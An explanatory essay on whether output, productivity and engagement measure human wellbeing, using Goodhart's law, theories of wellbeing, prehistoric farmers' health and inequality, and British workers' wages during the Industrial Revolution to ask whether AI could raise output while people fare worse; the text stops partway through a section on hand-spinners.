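# Output growth and human wellbeing as measures of beneficial AI

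## What do output, engagement and wellbeing measure, and how can they come apart?

Beneficial AI is a loose term for artificial intelligence that makes people's lives better. Developers, investors and governments often support the claim that AI is beneficial with measures that are easy to count, such as output (more goods and services), productivity (hours of work saved) and engagement (a growing number of users). Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person, and a technology can raise output, productivity and engagement without improving it.

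Farming and early industry both raised output, but there is evidence that each left many people with worse health, less autonomy (control over their own time, work and choices) or a smaller share of what they produced. In one well-known case, which the economist Robert Allen named Engels' pause, British output per worker rose for decades while real wages stagnated. A divergence here means a period in which output rises while health, autonomy or equality worsens for many people. Scholars dispute how severe the earlier divergences were and whether later gains made up for them. The questions for AI are whether systems, companies and governments that aim at productivity or engagement risk causing another divergence, and what people would need to measure to notice it.

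### Output and productivity

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a quarter or a year. Statisticians can calculate it by adding household consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracting imports. They count only final goods and services to avoid double counting. For example, the price of a new car already includes its tyres, so the tyres a carmaker buys are not counted separately, but a replacement tyre bought by a driver is. Statisticians also adjust for inflation when they compare one year with another.

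Productivity is output per worker or per hour worked, and the two measures can give different results. If everyone works 10% longer and produces 10% more, output per worker rises by 10% but output per hour does not change. Neither measure shows who receives the extra output or what happens to workers whom firms no longer need.

GDP relies on market prices, which make it possible to compute but also limit what it measures. In *Countries Need to Look Beyond GDP*, Jakobsdóttir and Sturgeon (2026), former leaders of Iceland and Scotland, write that GDP rises when loggers fell a forest and when crews clean up an oil spill, but not when a parent looks after a child. Estimates of the value of unpaid household work, including childcare, in the United States range from about 20% to nearly 50% of GDP, depending on the method. Some omissions make GDP understate benefits. For example, a free online service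 adds little to GDP, however much its users value it.

Simon Kuznets, who helped build the measure, warned Congress that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income". An economist on loan from the National Bureau of Economic Research, he planned and wrote the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), which answered a Senate request for figures on the economy. His two main reasons were that nobody can judge economic welfare without knowing how income is distributed among persons, and that no income figure covers what he called the reverse side of income, meaning how hard and unpleasant it was to earn. The Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* opens with Kuznets's warning in arguing that governments still watch GDP too closely.

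Kuznets also argued, in passages that Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* reproduces, that unless a "host of 'ifs'" holds, a 30% fall in national income does not mean a 30% fall in welfare, and a country with twice the income of another is not necessarily twice as well off. His own figures include uneven losses that a single total would not show. In the summary bulletin *National Income, 1929-1932*, Kuznets (1934) reported that income paid out to individuals fell by 40% between 1929 and 1932, while property incomes fell by only 30%. In a group of basic industries that included mining and manufacturing, total salaries fell by 41% and total wages by 60%.

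Despite these problems, GDP's defenders have a good case that it serves its original purpose. Policy Research in Macroeconomics recounts that before Kuznets's report, American policymakers could only guess how far the economy had shrunk. Without national accounts, a government cannot work out how large a stimulus it needs. IPSP (2026) repeats the 1934 warning but adds that household income is undoubtedly a major component of household welfare. Draft text for the 2025 edition of the United Nations' System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for GDP, similarly says that compilers routinely advise against reading GDP as a direct measure of wellbeing, but many users have done so anyway. The new edition has three chapters on wellbeing and sustainability, and United Nations (2025) slides encourage separate accounts for unpaid household services, health and education. A UN expert group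 has also proposed 31 indicators to use alongside GDP.

### Engagement

Engagement is how much people use a product, in minutes, clicks, messages or return visits. It is an attractive measure because the product generates the data. The Gradient essay *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* contrasts time-on-site, which is simple to record, with a sense of meaning or the quality of a relationship, which depends on the rest of a person's life and hardly shows up inside one app.

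Minutes of use don't show why someone stayed, what they would otherwise have done with the time, or whether they were glad of it afterwards. Higher engagement can even indicate a less helpful product, since a chatbot that needs ten messages to settle a tax question generates more engagement than one that settles it in a single message. But people do tend to return to things that help them, and a product has to be used to benefit anyone. A defender of engagement will say that if people choose to spend an hour with a chatbot, that is evidence that the hour was worth it to them. How strong that evidence is depends on what wellbeing is.

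### Theories of wellbeing and the measures that suit them

Wealth is good only as a means to something else, whereas wellbeing is what ultimately makes a life go well for the person living it. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) makes this distinction and sorts theories of wellbeing into the three families now standard in philosophy.

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, so they have reason to prefer mood reports, in which people record how they feel at various moments. Jeremy Bentham's version of hedonism suggests weighting each experience by its intensity and duration. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel, while you believed them to be real. Many people would refuse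 to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels from the inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against treating this as a quick refutation. A hedonist can reply that people get more pleasure when they pursue other things for their own sake, so hedonism would itself lead us to expect the intuition against the machine.

According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists adopted this view partly for practical reasons. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, while choices can be observed and used to infer preferences and put a money value on them. Market prices and the defence of engagement both rely on choices as a measure of wellbeing. Derek Parfit's case of addiction is a problem for this approach. Suppose a free and plentiful drug gives no pleasure but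 creates a strong desire for itself every morning, and going without it hurts. Someone who takes it satisfies a strong desire every day but has no reason to be glad of it. Desire theorists can reply by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed. Either reply weakens the link between wellbeing and observed behaviour, because clicks don't show what people want for their lives as a whole or what they would want if fully informed.

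Life satisfaction is a person's own rating of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. It doesn't fit neatly into either family. Many researchers who use it seem to assume that a life goes well if the person living it is content with it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a kind of hedonism. But people answering the question presumably compare the life they have with the life they want. If so, the rating summarises their most general desires. The measure suits anyone who thinks people are the best judges of their own lives.

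The remaining family is objective list theories, which hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people, and not merely because they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. Measuring wellbeing on this view requires at least one indicator for each item on the list. Critics call such lists elitist because they may include goods that a given person neither enjoys nor wants. One reply is to count an item only when the person enjoys or wants it. Another is to put autonomy on the list. A third is that a theory of what is good for people does not by itself justify imposing it on them.

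The economist Amartya Sen's capabilities approach also leads to a set of indicators, but by different reasoning. Sen distinguishes functionings, the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life, from capabilities, the real opportunities to achieve them. Someone who is fasting may be as hungry as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat. Income is a poor guide to capability because people differ in what they can do with it; a wheelchair user may need more money to get to the same job. Sen also distrusts reports of satisfaction, because people who have been deprived for a long time may learn to want little.

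In practice, theories of wellbeing overlap a good deal. The Gradient finds no consensus on what wellbeing is, but wide agreement that close relationships, meaningful work, a sense of growth and good emotional experiences make lives go better. The choice of theory matters most where the measures disagree.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical economy, five households each earn $20,000 a year, and all output becomes household income. After a new technology arrives, one household earns $60,000 and the other four earn $18,000 each. Every household used to work 40 hours a week, but the four poorer ones now work 50.

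| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (total income) | 100 | 132 | +32% |
| Mean household income | 20 | 26.4 | +32% |
| Median household income | 20 | 18 | −10% |
| Total weekly hours | 200 | 240 | +20% |
| Output per weekly hour | 0.50 | 0.55 | +10% |
| Income per weekly hour, four poorer households | 0.50 | 0.36 | −28% |

Output and productivity are both up, but four households in five are worse off. Median income shows part of their loss, the gap in distribution that Kuznets described, but it does not show how many hours they work. A household that earns 18 for a 40-hour week looks the same in a table of incomes as one that earns 18 for a 50-hour week. To see the difference, researchers have to collect data on working hours and compare them with incomes.

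A defender of growth can fairly answer that the economy now has the means to make everyone richer. A tax of 8 on the top household, shared equally among the other four, would bring them back to 20 and still leave the top household with 52. Total wellbeing has not necessarily fallen, either. Suppose, as wellbeing researchers often do, that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. The top household then gains ln(60/20), about 1.10, and the others together lose 4 × ln(20/18), about 0.42, so the total rises if only income counts. The extra hours reverse that result if each of the four households would give up more than about 16% of its income to avoid working them, which is plausible, since they make up a fifth of the working week.

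Some measures of wellbeing would also fail to show the loss. An economist who relies on choices may note that the four households accepted the longer hours and conclude that they preferred them to the alternatives. That is true, but it doesn't show whether the alternatives had got worse. Mood reports would reflect tired evenings. Life satisfaction might fall, or might recover as people got used to the new week. A set of indicators would show the change only if it included working time.

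### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a quantity that people measure or pursue because it usually goes along with what they care about. GDP can serve as a proxy for living standards, and engagement for usefulness. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to become less reliable once people or systems aim at it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist who noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down when the authorities used them for control. In schools, for example, standardised tests are so coarse that pupils can score high without thinking critically, according to The Gradient.

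Outright manipulation is one way for this to happen. Authoritarian governments, for example, report faster GDP growth than satellite images of night-time light would lead one to expect. But the law does not need cheating, since selection is enough. Let the minutes that people spend on an app be

m = u + h,

where u is the minutes they are glad of and h the minutes they would rather have back. A company tries many versions and launches the one with the highest m. If u and h vary independently across versions, each along a bell curve and with the same spread, then on average half of the winner's lead comes from h. In general the share is var(h) / (var(u) + var(h)), so it grows when holding people's attention is easier to vary than helping them. And if the features that hold people also get in the way of the useful ones, u and h move in opposite directions, and the winning version can have a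 lower u than the average version. Minutes were a decent guide to usefulness before anyone chose by them, and nobody in the company need have intended harm.

### What developers, companies and governments aim at

People arguing about AI often conflate training objectives, product measures and policy targets. A training objective is a number that an automatic procedure raises or lowers by adjusting the model. Developers usually train a language model first to predict the next word of a text, and may later reward answers that human raters prefer. A product measure, such as weekly users or the share of subscribers who renew, is a figure managers use to decide what to launch, keep or drop. A policy target is a figure that a government commits to reaching, such as a rate of GDP growth or a share of firms using AI.

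A measure can serve as a training reward, a criterion for choosing which product to launch, or a government target. It can be a proxy subject to Goodhart's law in each role, but its use in one doesn't imply its use in another. When critics say that a chatbot "is optimised for engagement", they may mean that developers used engagement as a reward in training. They may also mean that a company compared two finished versions and launched the one that brought more people back, even though neither was trained on engagement. A government that wants higher productivity acts through subsidies, purchasing and regulation rather than directly on models, and it could meet its target while the companies it subsidises optimise for something else.

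Developers can respond to a flawed reward by changing it and retraining the model. A product measure is harder to give up if the company's revenue depends on it, and governments may have written a policy target into budgets and election promises.

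## Did farming make people worse off while it raised output?

People began farming about 12,000 years ago in the Middle East's Fertile Crescent, and later did so independently in several other parts of the world. Farming raised the output of land. Hunter-gatherers need large territories because most of what grows wild is inedible. Farmers fill a field with plants they can eat and store the surplus, so the same area can feed many more people. We can't infer from this how much food each person had or how many hours they worked to get it. Nobody recorded either, so researchers judge how early farmers fared mainly from their skeletons.

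### What skeletons show about health

Researchers commonly use adult height to judge childhood health, because children who are often hungry or ill grow less. They estimate height from the thigh bone and other long bones, while economic historians studying industrial Britain use recorded heights for the same purpose. Teeth and skulls can also show signs of poor health. Illness or hunger while a child's adult teeth are forming can leave permanent bands of thin enamel. Infection or poor nutrition can make bone marrow expand, which leaves porous patches on the skull or in the roof of the eye sockets.

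In the 1980s, researchers linked the arrival of farming to shorter adults and more bone disease, and later studies mostly supported the link, according to the review *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2021). It suggests that the causes were famine, a narrower diet and the infections that spread in permanent settlements.

But height also depends on genes. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that early farmers in western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean were about 10 cm shorter than the foragers before them. It also notes that inherited differences explain about 80% of the variation in height within many modern populations. Migrants brought farming to much of Europe, so the farmers may have been shorter because they came from a shorter population, even if they were as healthy as the foragers.

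To separate these explanations, Marciniak and colleagues studied 167 Europeans who lived between 38,000 and 2,400 years ago and for whom they had both DNA and a height estimate. They gave each person a polygenic score, which predicts height by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, as estimated in modern Europeans. They then compared each person's height with the average expected for someone of the same sex and score. After this adjustment, people of the Neolithic, the first farming period, were on average 3.82 cm shorter than earlier foragers. The gap narrowed in later periods.

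| Period | People | Average height relative to Neolithic people, allowing for polygenic score | Skeletons with at least one sign of stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers (Upper Palaeolithic and Mesolithic) | 23 | +3.82 cm | 3 of 5 |
| Neolithic | 46 | 0 | 14 of 18 |
| Copper Age | 60 | +1.95 cm | 10 of 18 |
| Bronze Age | 31 | +2.70 cm | 12 of 13 |
| Iron Age | 7 | +3.27 cm | 2 of 4 |

The enamel bands and porous patches were most common in the Bronze Age, even though height had largely recovered by then. Five foragers are too few to show whether farming made these marks more common.

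The result for height is uncertain too. If foragers and Neolithic farmers did not differ, a gap this large would still turn up by chance about 4% of the time. The polygenic score explains only about 8% of the variation in height in the sample, so it may miss much of the genetic difference between populations. When the researchers also adjusted for overall ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm, which chance would produce about 12% of the time, and the difference between Neolithic and later people shrank to 0.38 cm. Marciniak and colleagues consider this adjustment an overcorrection because it partly counts the same genes twice. But they accept that migrants from the steppe may have brought genes for greater height into Europe from about 5,000 years ago, which could explain some of the apparent recovery.

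A larger study, *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence on the stature of prehistoric Europeans* (Cox, Kaymak-Loveless and colleagues, 2025), suggests a smaller effect. It compared thigh bones and DNA from 659 people across western Eurasia and found that Neolithic people were only modestly shorter than the Mesolithic foragers who preceded them, and that genes accounted for at least part of the difference. The gap may be larger in the 2022 study partly because eight of its 23 foragers came from the Upper Palaeolithic, before heights had begun to fall.

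### Regional differences

In most of the regions covered by *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023), people were already getting smaller before they farmed. The researchers estimated height from 3,507 skeletons at 366 sites in Europe, the Levant (the eastern Mediterranean coast and its hinterland), the Nile Valley, South Asia and China. In the Levant, men's height fell between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago and then held steady. In southern Europe, heights fell between 10,000 and 6,000 years ago, a period that includes the arrival of farming. Heights changed little in China for most of the period and declined in South Asia over many thousands of years. Heights rose in central Europe from about 8,000 years ago and in northern Europe from about 7,000 years ago.

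Stock and colleagues suggest that body size was more stable where people domesticated local species slowly and kept foraging for a long time. They link the gains in body size in central and northern Europe to milk, because the genetic ability to digest it in adulthood spread there in roughly the same era. Cox and colleagues add some support, finding that ancient people who carried the variant were a fifth of a standard deviation taller, or roughly a centimetre.

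This is good evidence against a universal drop in height when farming began, but weaker evidence that farming was harmless. People in the Levant were settling down and gathering wild grain as early as 20,000 years ago, so the decline there may reflect a gradual move towards farming life. Height can also rise from a low starting point. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 skeletons from central and southeast Europe and found that growth was stunted after farming arrived, then gradually recovered over 6,000 years.

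Diet may explain some of the regional variation. A different study found that Europe's early farmers shrank most in the south. In *D-termining factors influencing phenotypic evolution in prehistoric Europe*, a letter about that study, Uzoigwe (2026) proposes that farmers' diets contained much less vitamin D than foragers' diets. Nobody has yet tested this against the skeletal data.

### The osteological paradox

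In 1992 James Wood and colleagues described a deeper problem, the osteological paradox, in which a healthier population can leave sicker-looking skeletons. McFadden, Anderson and colleagues explain in *From Optimism to Opportunity* (2026) that lesions take time to form, so a skeleton with lesions belonged to someone who survived an illness at least for a while. A skeleton without lesions may have belonged to someone who was never ill or who died before lesions could form.

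Suppose an infection strikes 100 children in each of two villages. In the first, 60 die before the infection marks their bones, and the 40 survivors have marks. In the second, where children are better nourished, 10 die and 90 survive with marks. Anyone who treats the marks as a sign of poor health will wrongly conclude that the second village was worse off.

The same bias can affect height comparisons. If small, weak children died more often among foragers than among farmers, the foragers who reached adulthood would be taller even if their childhoods had been no healthier. Cemetery skeletons are also a poor sample of the living population, because people who die at a given age tend to be frailer than those who survive it.

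Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing lesions with ages at death. In medieval London, people with active lesions died younger than their peers, while people with healed lesions lived longer. Among Ancestral Puebloans in North America, people with enamel defects had a higher risk of death. Counting marked skeletons can therefore mislead, but the marks are still evidence about health.

Ancient DNA provides evidence of disease without relying on lesions. *Natural Selection of a Virus-Protective FUT2 Variant Following the Transition to Agriculture* (2025) reports that a gene variant protecting against some viruses was virtually absent in Europe before 8,000 years ago but reached 37% frequency by 6,000 years ago. Migration can also spread a variant, but if natural selection drove the increase, viruses were killing people who lacked the variant or reducing the number of children they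 raised.

Livestock diseases probably did their worst damage after the time of the first farmers. According to *Paleopathology Meets Public Health* (2026), DNA from microbes that jump from animals to people first appears in human remains from about 6,500 years ago and peaks about 5,000 years ago. These infections came too late to explain why the earliest farmers were short, unless researchers have missed earlier ones.

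### The Malthusian mechanism

The English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth tends to cancel improvements in living standards. A better crop gives each person more food, and better-fed people have more children who survive. But the amount of land stays the same, so each additional worker adds less food than the one before. Food per person falls until births no longer exceed deaths, which leaves a larger population that is no better fed than before.

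In a simple version, food per person is

y = A√(T/N),

where A is the quality of farming methods, T the amount of land and N the number of people. Suppose the population is stable only when y equals some level y*. If better methods raise A by 20%, each person at first has 20% more food. The population then grows until y returns to y*, which happens when N is 1.2², or 1.44, times its old size. Total output has risen by 44% and food per person hasn't risen at all. If the population grows by 0.1% a year on average, the adjustment takes about 365 years, so many generations do eat better in the meantime.

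This explains why farming might bring no lasting gain, but for people to end up with less food than before, y* itself has to fall. Settled life can lower it because women who live in one place have shorter gaps between births, as *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* (2016) notes. A farming population can therefore keep growing on so little food that a mobile one would have stopped growing. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (2020) places this in a wider theory that farming changed how human bodies divide energy between growth, health and reproduction. Infectious disease, by contrast, raises the death rate, which leaves the survivors with more land and food each. But it also makes them sicker, so food per person and health can move in opposite directions.

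Recent evidence on height fits the mechanism. In November 2026 the University of Tübingen announced a study of human height over 7,000 years in *Stature reveals trends from 7,000 years of economic history* (2026). In its sample of 18,457 adults from 783 sites in Europe and Asia, better technology predicted denser populations but not taller people, according to Anthropology.net's *Ancient Human Height Didn't Track Technology* (2026). Avi Blizovsky (2026) reports on Hayadan that average height fell in most regions between the early Middle Ages and the late 19th century. In Japan, women's estimated height fell steeply between 500 and 1900, though the change for men was not statistically significant.

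The mechanism doesn't explain as well why Europeans grew taller from the Copper Age to the Iron Age, unless migration was the cause. If milk was the cause, a new food improved health for thousands of years before population growth could cancel the gain. Populations also didn't always grow. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* (2026) describes a "Neolithic decline" around 3000 BC, when populations fell across much of northwestern Europe.

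A defender of farming can also argue that it supported more people. In the example, 44% more people are alive at any one time, and the additional lives may well have been worth living. Average height and food per person don't count the value of those lives. Total output rises, but it would rise just as much if the additional people were miserable.

### Inequality among early farmers

Archaeologists long expected farming to produce inequality, because stored grain, herds and fields are easier to accumulate and pass on to children than wild food is. They test this by comparing house sizes. *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* (2025) supports using house sizes as a guide to income inequality in preindustrial societies and as a cautious estimate of wealth inequality. Archaeologists summarise the differences with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every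 household has the same amount and approaches 1 when one household has everything. An economy in which one household earns $60,000 and four earn $18,000 each has a Gini of about 0.25.

*100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (Kerig, Crema and colleagues, 2025) compared house sizes in nine regions during the 2,000 years before and after crop farming became common. Most regions had a median Gini coefficient for house size between 0.2 and 0.3, where 0 means all houses are the same size. The study found no robust change in inequality after the spread of crops, livestock or animals that pulled ploughs, although there was a weak sign that it rose after crops spread. The data from western Asia were good enough to suggest that inequality really did change little there, but the Andes had too few sites to tell. The method is also limited because large houses may simply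 hold large families, and comparing houses within a settlement misses inequality between settlements.

A rival hypothesis is that inequality came later, once ploughs had made land scarcer than labour. Duffy, Wilkes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin*, using data from 110 sites in and around present-day Hungary. The Gini coefficient for house size averaged about 0.21 between 6000 and 1000 BC, with no significant difference between the earlier and later parts of the period, although few houses survive from the middle. Grave goods were more unequal, but their average Gini rose only from 0.73 to 0.75, though differences between cemeteries widened in the Bronze Age. The researchers argue that communities limited inequality by burying valuables with the dead, splitting up, and putting spare labour into shared projects such as huge ditches.

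States and cities seem to have mattered more for inequality than farming did. In ancient Southwest Asia, larger settlements were more unequal only if they were major centres of politically complex societies, according to *The emergence of urban scaling in Ancient Southwest Asia* (2026). Surplus food made great wealth possible, but rulers and institutions affected who got that wealth.

### Autonomy and the first states

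The political scientist James C. Scott made a similar argument about autonomy in *Against the Grain* (2017). People in Mesopotamia farmed and lived in settled communities for thousands of years before states appeared there. Scott argued that early states depended on cereals because cereals are easy to tax. Wheat and barley ripen above ground at a predictable time, so a tax collector can see the crop, measure it and carry it away. Farmers who grow tubers such as cassava can leave them in the ground until the collector has gone. Early states also needed labour, which they got by taking captives and forcing people to work. Scott suggested that some city walls served to keep taxpayers in as well as enemies out, and that a state's subjects may often have been relieved when it collapsed.

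*The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) offers evidence for a more favourable view of early government. It studies places in southern Iraq where rivers had changed course and left farmers without water. States were more likely to form there, even though the land had become less productive and so gave a ruler who only wanted to extract grain less reason to come. The inhabitants needed canals that single households could not easily build, and they paid tribute in return for irrigation. Both accounts could be right, since a government that began by organising canals could later have stopped its subjects from leaving.

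The freedom to leave may be the best available clue to autonomy among farmers who had no state. In the Carpathian Basin, settlements became shorter-lived from the Late Neolithic onwards, and Duffy and colleagues interpret this as people leaving when conflict grew or would-be leaders demanded too much. But people may have left for other reasons, such as exhausted soil. Researchers can compare heights and house sizes across periods, but they have no such measure of autonomy.

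### How far farming fits the pattern

The evidence that farming made people worse off while raising output is strongest for health. Early farmers in parts of Europe were probably somewhat less healthy than the foragers before them, and recovery took thousands of years, but the loss was smaller and less widespread than older studies implied. The best current evidence suggests that farming itself did not soon make communities much more unequal, and it links larger wealth gaps to cities and states. On autonomy, Scott's case is plausible for people whom early states taxed and forced to work, but there is little direct evidence that farmers outside those states had less control over their lives than foragers.

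## Did the Industrial Revolution harm workers before it helped them?

Historians know far more about Britain's early industrial workers than about the first farmers, because employers, parishes and parliamentary committees kept written records. During the Industrial Revolution, between about 1760 and 1840, manufacturers moved spinning and weaving out of cottages and into factories, and cities grew quickly around them. By 1900 British workers were clearly better off than their great-grandparents, but historians disagree about the decades in between. Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living* divides them into pessimists, who think ordinary people's living standards fell, and optimists, who think they rose. The argument grew fiercer during the Cold War because it was also about capitalism.

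### Wages and output per worker

In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused English industrialists of growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared this claim with estimates of national output and of real wages, meaning pay adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The worst period was 1800 to 1830, when real wages did not grow.

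| Period | Growth of output per worker, per year | Growth of real wages, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen explains the pause in wage growth through investment. New technology made capital more valuable, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. In his model, savings come from property owners and pay for mills, machines and railways. While such equipment is scarce, profits are high and wages stagnate, but once there is enough of it, wages rise in line with productivity. If this is right, higher wages in 1810 would have meant less investment and slower growth later, which is a serious point in defence of growth. But a labourer who started work at 15 in 1800 was 55 by 1840, so many of the workers whose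 wages stagnated saw little of the later gains.

Other economic historians have found larger gains. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson concluded that workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein replied in *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Crafts compared more recent estimates and found that Allen had overstated the growth of output per worker.

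| Measure | Rise, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer data used by Crafts | 38% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's figures show no pause, because wages in them grew faster than output per worker. In Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's figures, wages almost kept up with output per worker.

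The estimates differ partly because historians have to decide, from patchy records, what a working family bought and what it paid. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) gives an example in which real farm wages rose by 8% between 1770 and 1833 on Allen's price index and by 13% on Clark's.

Another reason is the number of days people worked. Many wage series multiply a labourer's daily pay by an assumed 250 days a year. Humphries and Weisdorf (2016), in *Unreal Wages?*, avoided this assumption by collecting the pay of unskilled men hired by the year, including the value of their food and lodging. Those men's real incomes grew continuously after 1650. If day labourers earned about as much in a year as men on annual contracts, they must have worked as many as 325 days a year in the industrial period, which at the same daily rate brings in 30% more than 250 days. Families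 therefore earned some of the extra income by giving up days of rest.

Estimates also differ in whose income they count. Humphries and Weisdorf's series covers only men, whereas Feinstein included women's earnings and allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the higher costs of city life. Suppose a man's weekly pay rises from 10 shillings to 11, but his wife loses the 2 shillings she earned by spinning. A series of men's wages would show a 10% gain, even though the household's income fell from 12 shillings to 11.

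Averages also hide differences between workers. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, Allen (2021) finds that wage inequality increased between 1770 and 1840 while the average real wage was flat. If so, some workers' real pay must have fallen.

### Did profits grow at workers' expense?

Engels also claimed that owners were taking a growing share of what workers produced. Allen's figures support this. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% by the mid-nineteenth, while the share going to profits more than doubled.

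Crafts argues that this result comes from using the wrong prices. Suppose a mill worker's weekly pay buys either ten yards of the mill's cloth or ten loaves of bread. The price of cloth halves, while the worker's pay and the price of bread stay the same. The pay now buys twenty yards of cloth but still only ten loaves. The worker lives no better, but the employer has to sell twice as much cloth to cover the same pay. Something like this happened in Britain, where the price of exports such as cotton cloth fell rapidly while food remained expensive.

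To calculate labour's share, Crafts therefore adjusts wages for the prices of what Britain produced, using

labour's share = (w/p) / (Y/L),

where w is the average money wage, p the price level of British output, Y real output and L the number of workers. Crafts starts from a share of 55.8% in 1800. By 1840 wages measured in this way had risen by 34.2% and output per worker by 26.4%, so labour's share was 55.8% × 1.342/1.264, or about 59.2%. Allen's estimate for 1840 is 49%. Profits did grow on Crafts's figures, from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but almost entirely at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 21.8% to 8.5%.

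The claim that factory owners took labour's share is now the weakest part of Engels' pause, because Crafts had annual estimates of output and prices that did not exist when Allen wrote in 2009. The claim about living standards is better supported. Even on Crafts's figures, what workers could buy with their earnings rose by less than 5% between 1800 and 1830, about half as fast as output per worker. But Crafts used Allen's pessimistic wage series, and the gap would shrink or disappear with Clark's.

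### Health, heights and working hours

English life expectancy at birth rose by five years between 1760 and 1800, then stagnated for the next half-century (Gallardo Albarrán, 2022, *Industrialization, health and human welfare*). Conditions were much worse in the industrial cities, where families that moved for better pay could earn more but die younger. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, and in parts of the city 7,095 people shared 33 privies. Acemoglu and Johnson describe epidemics of cholera and typhoid, widespread tuberculosis and death rates that rose from the 1820s. In 1998 Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in large provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s.

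Most studies of height also find that health or nutrition got worse, according to *Living standards and inequality in the Industrial Revolution* (Blum and McLaughlin, 2019). But much of the evidence comes from institutions such as armies and prisons, whose records are not a random sample of the population. When civilian jobs pay well, tall and healthy men have less reason to enlist, so army recruits can get shorter while the population gets taller. Howard Bodenhorn and colleagues argued in 2017 that this selection could explain the apparent decline in height.

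Blum and McLaughlin reduce the problem by comparing social classes at one point in time. James David Forbes, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, measured 800 students in the 1830s, and they compared those students' heights with the heights of working-class youths. The gap was widest in Ireland, then England, and somewhat narrower in Scotland. An earlier comparison of rich and poor English boys found a difference of 22 cm at age 16, though well-fed boys have their growth spurt earlier, so the gap between grown men was smaller. These comparisons are good evidence that poor children grew up in much worse conditions than rich ones, but they can't show whether industrialisation widened the gap.

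Working time increased from roughly 2,500 hours a year to 3,200, or about 62 hours a week with no holidays. The increase had stopped by 1800, before most factories existed.

Gallardo-Albarrán and de Jong (2021), in *Optimism or pessimism?*, combined real wages, life expectancy, working time and inequality into one measure of welfare. This measure fell by about 0.3% a year between 1760 and 1800, because longer hours, rising inequality and lower wages outweighed the gain in life expectancy. It then rose by about 0.7% a year until 1850 as wages grew. Over the whole period, better health added more to welfare than higher wages did. Gallardo Albarrán's earlier paper, *A composite perspective on British living standards during the Industrial Revolution* (2016), likewise found that health may have contributed at least as much as wages, even using the most optimistic wage estimate.

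This is a problem for pessimists who look only at pay. It's weaker evidence that industry was good for health, because life expectancy rose before 1800 and stopped rising as the factory cities grew. The measure also leaves out pollution, schooling and the effect of factories on daily life, as Gallardo Albarrán acknowledges. Its dating of the bad decades depends on which wage series is used. Its own series shows real wages falling before 1800 and growing afterwards, while Allen's shows them growing slowly before 1800 and then stagnating.

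The free-market think tank AIER notes that the measure grew by 39% between 1800 and 1850, compared with 32% for GDP per person, and concludes that industrialisation greatly improved life even for the poorest. But a national average can't show how the poorest fared, and over the full period from 1760 to 1850 the gain in welfare was about a fifth smaller than the gain in GDP per person.

### The hand-spinners

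Textile workers' losses are easier to trace to particular machines. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut this to 2,000 hours in 1780, and powered versions cut it to 300 by about 1795.

Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* disputes the view, held by many economists during the Industrial Revolution, that this change had been painless because cheap yarn created so much work in weaving. Around 1770, about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, spun by hand. Nearly all of them were women, who could do it at home and fit it around seasonal farm work. In 1851 the new textile factories employed less than 1% of the population, and over half of those workers were men and boys.

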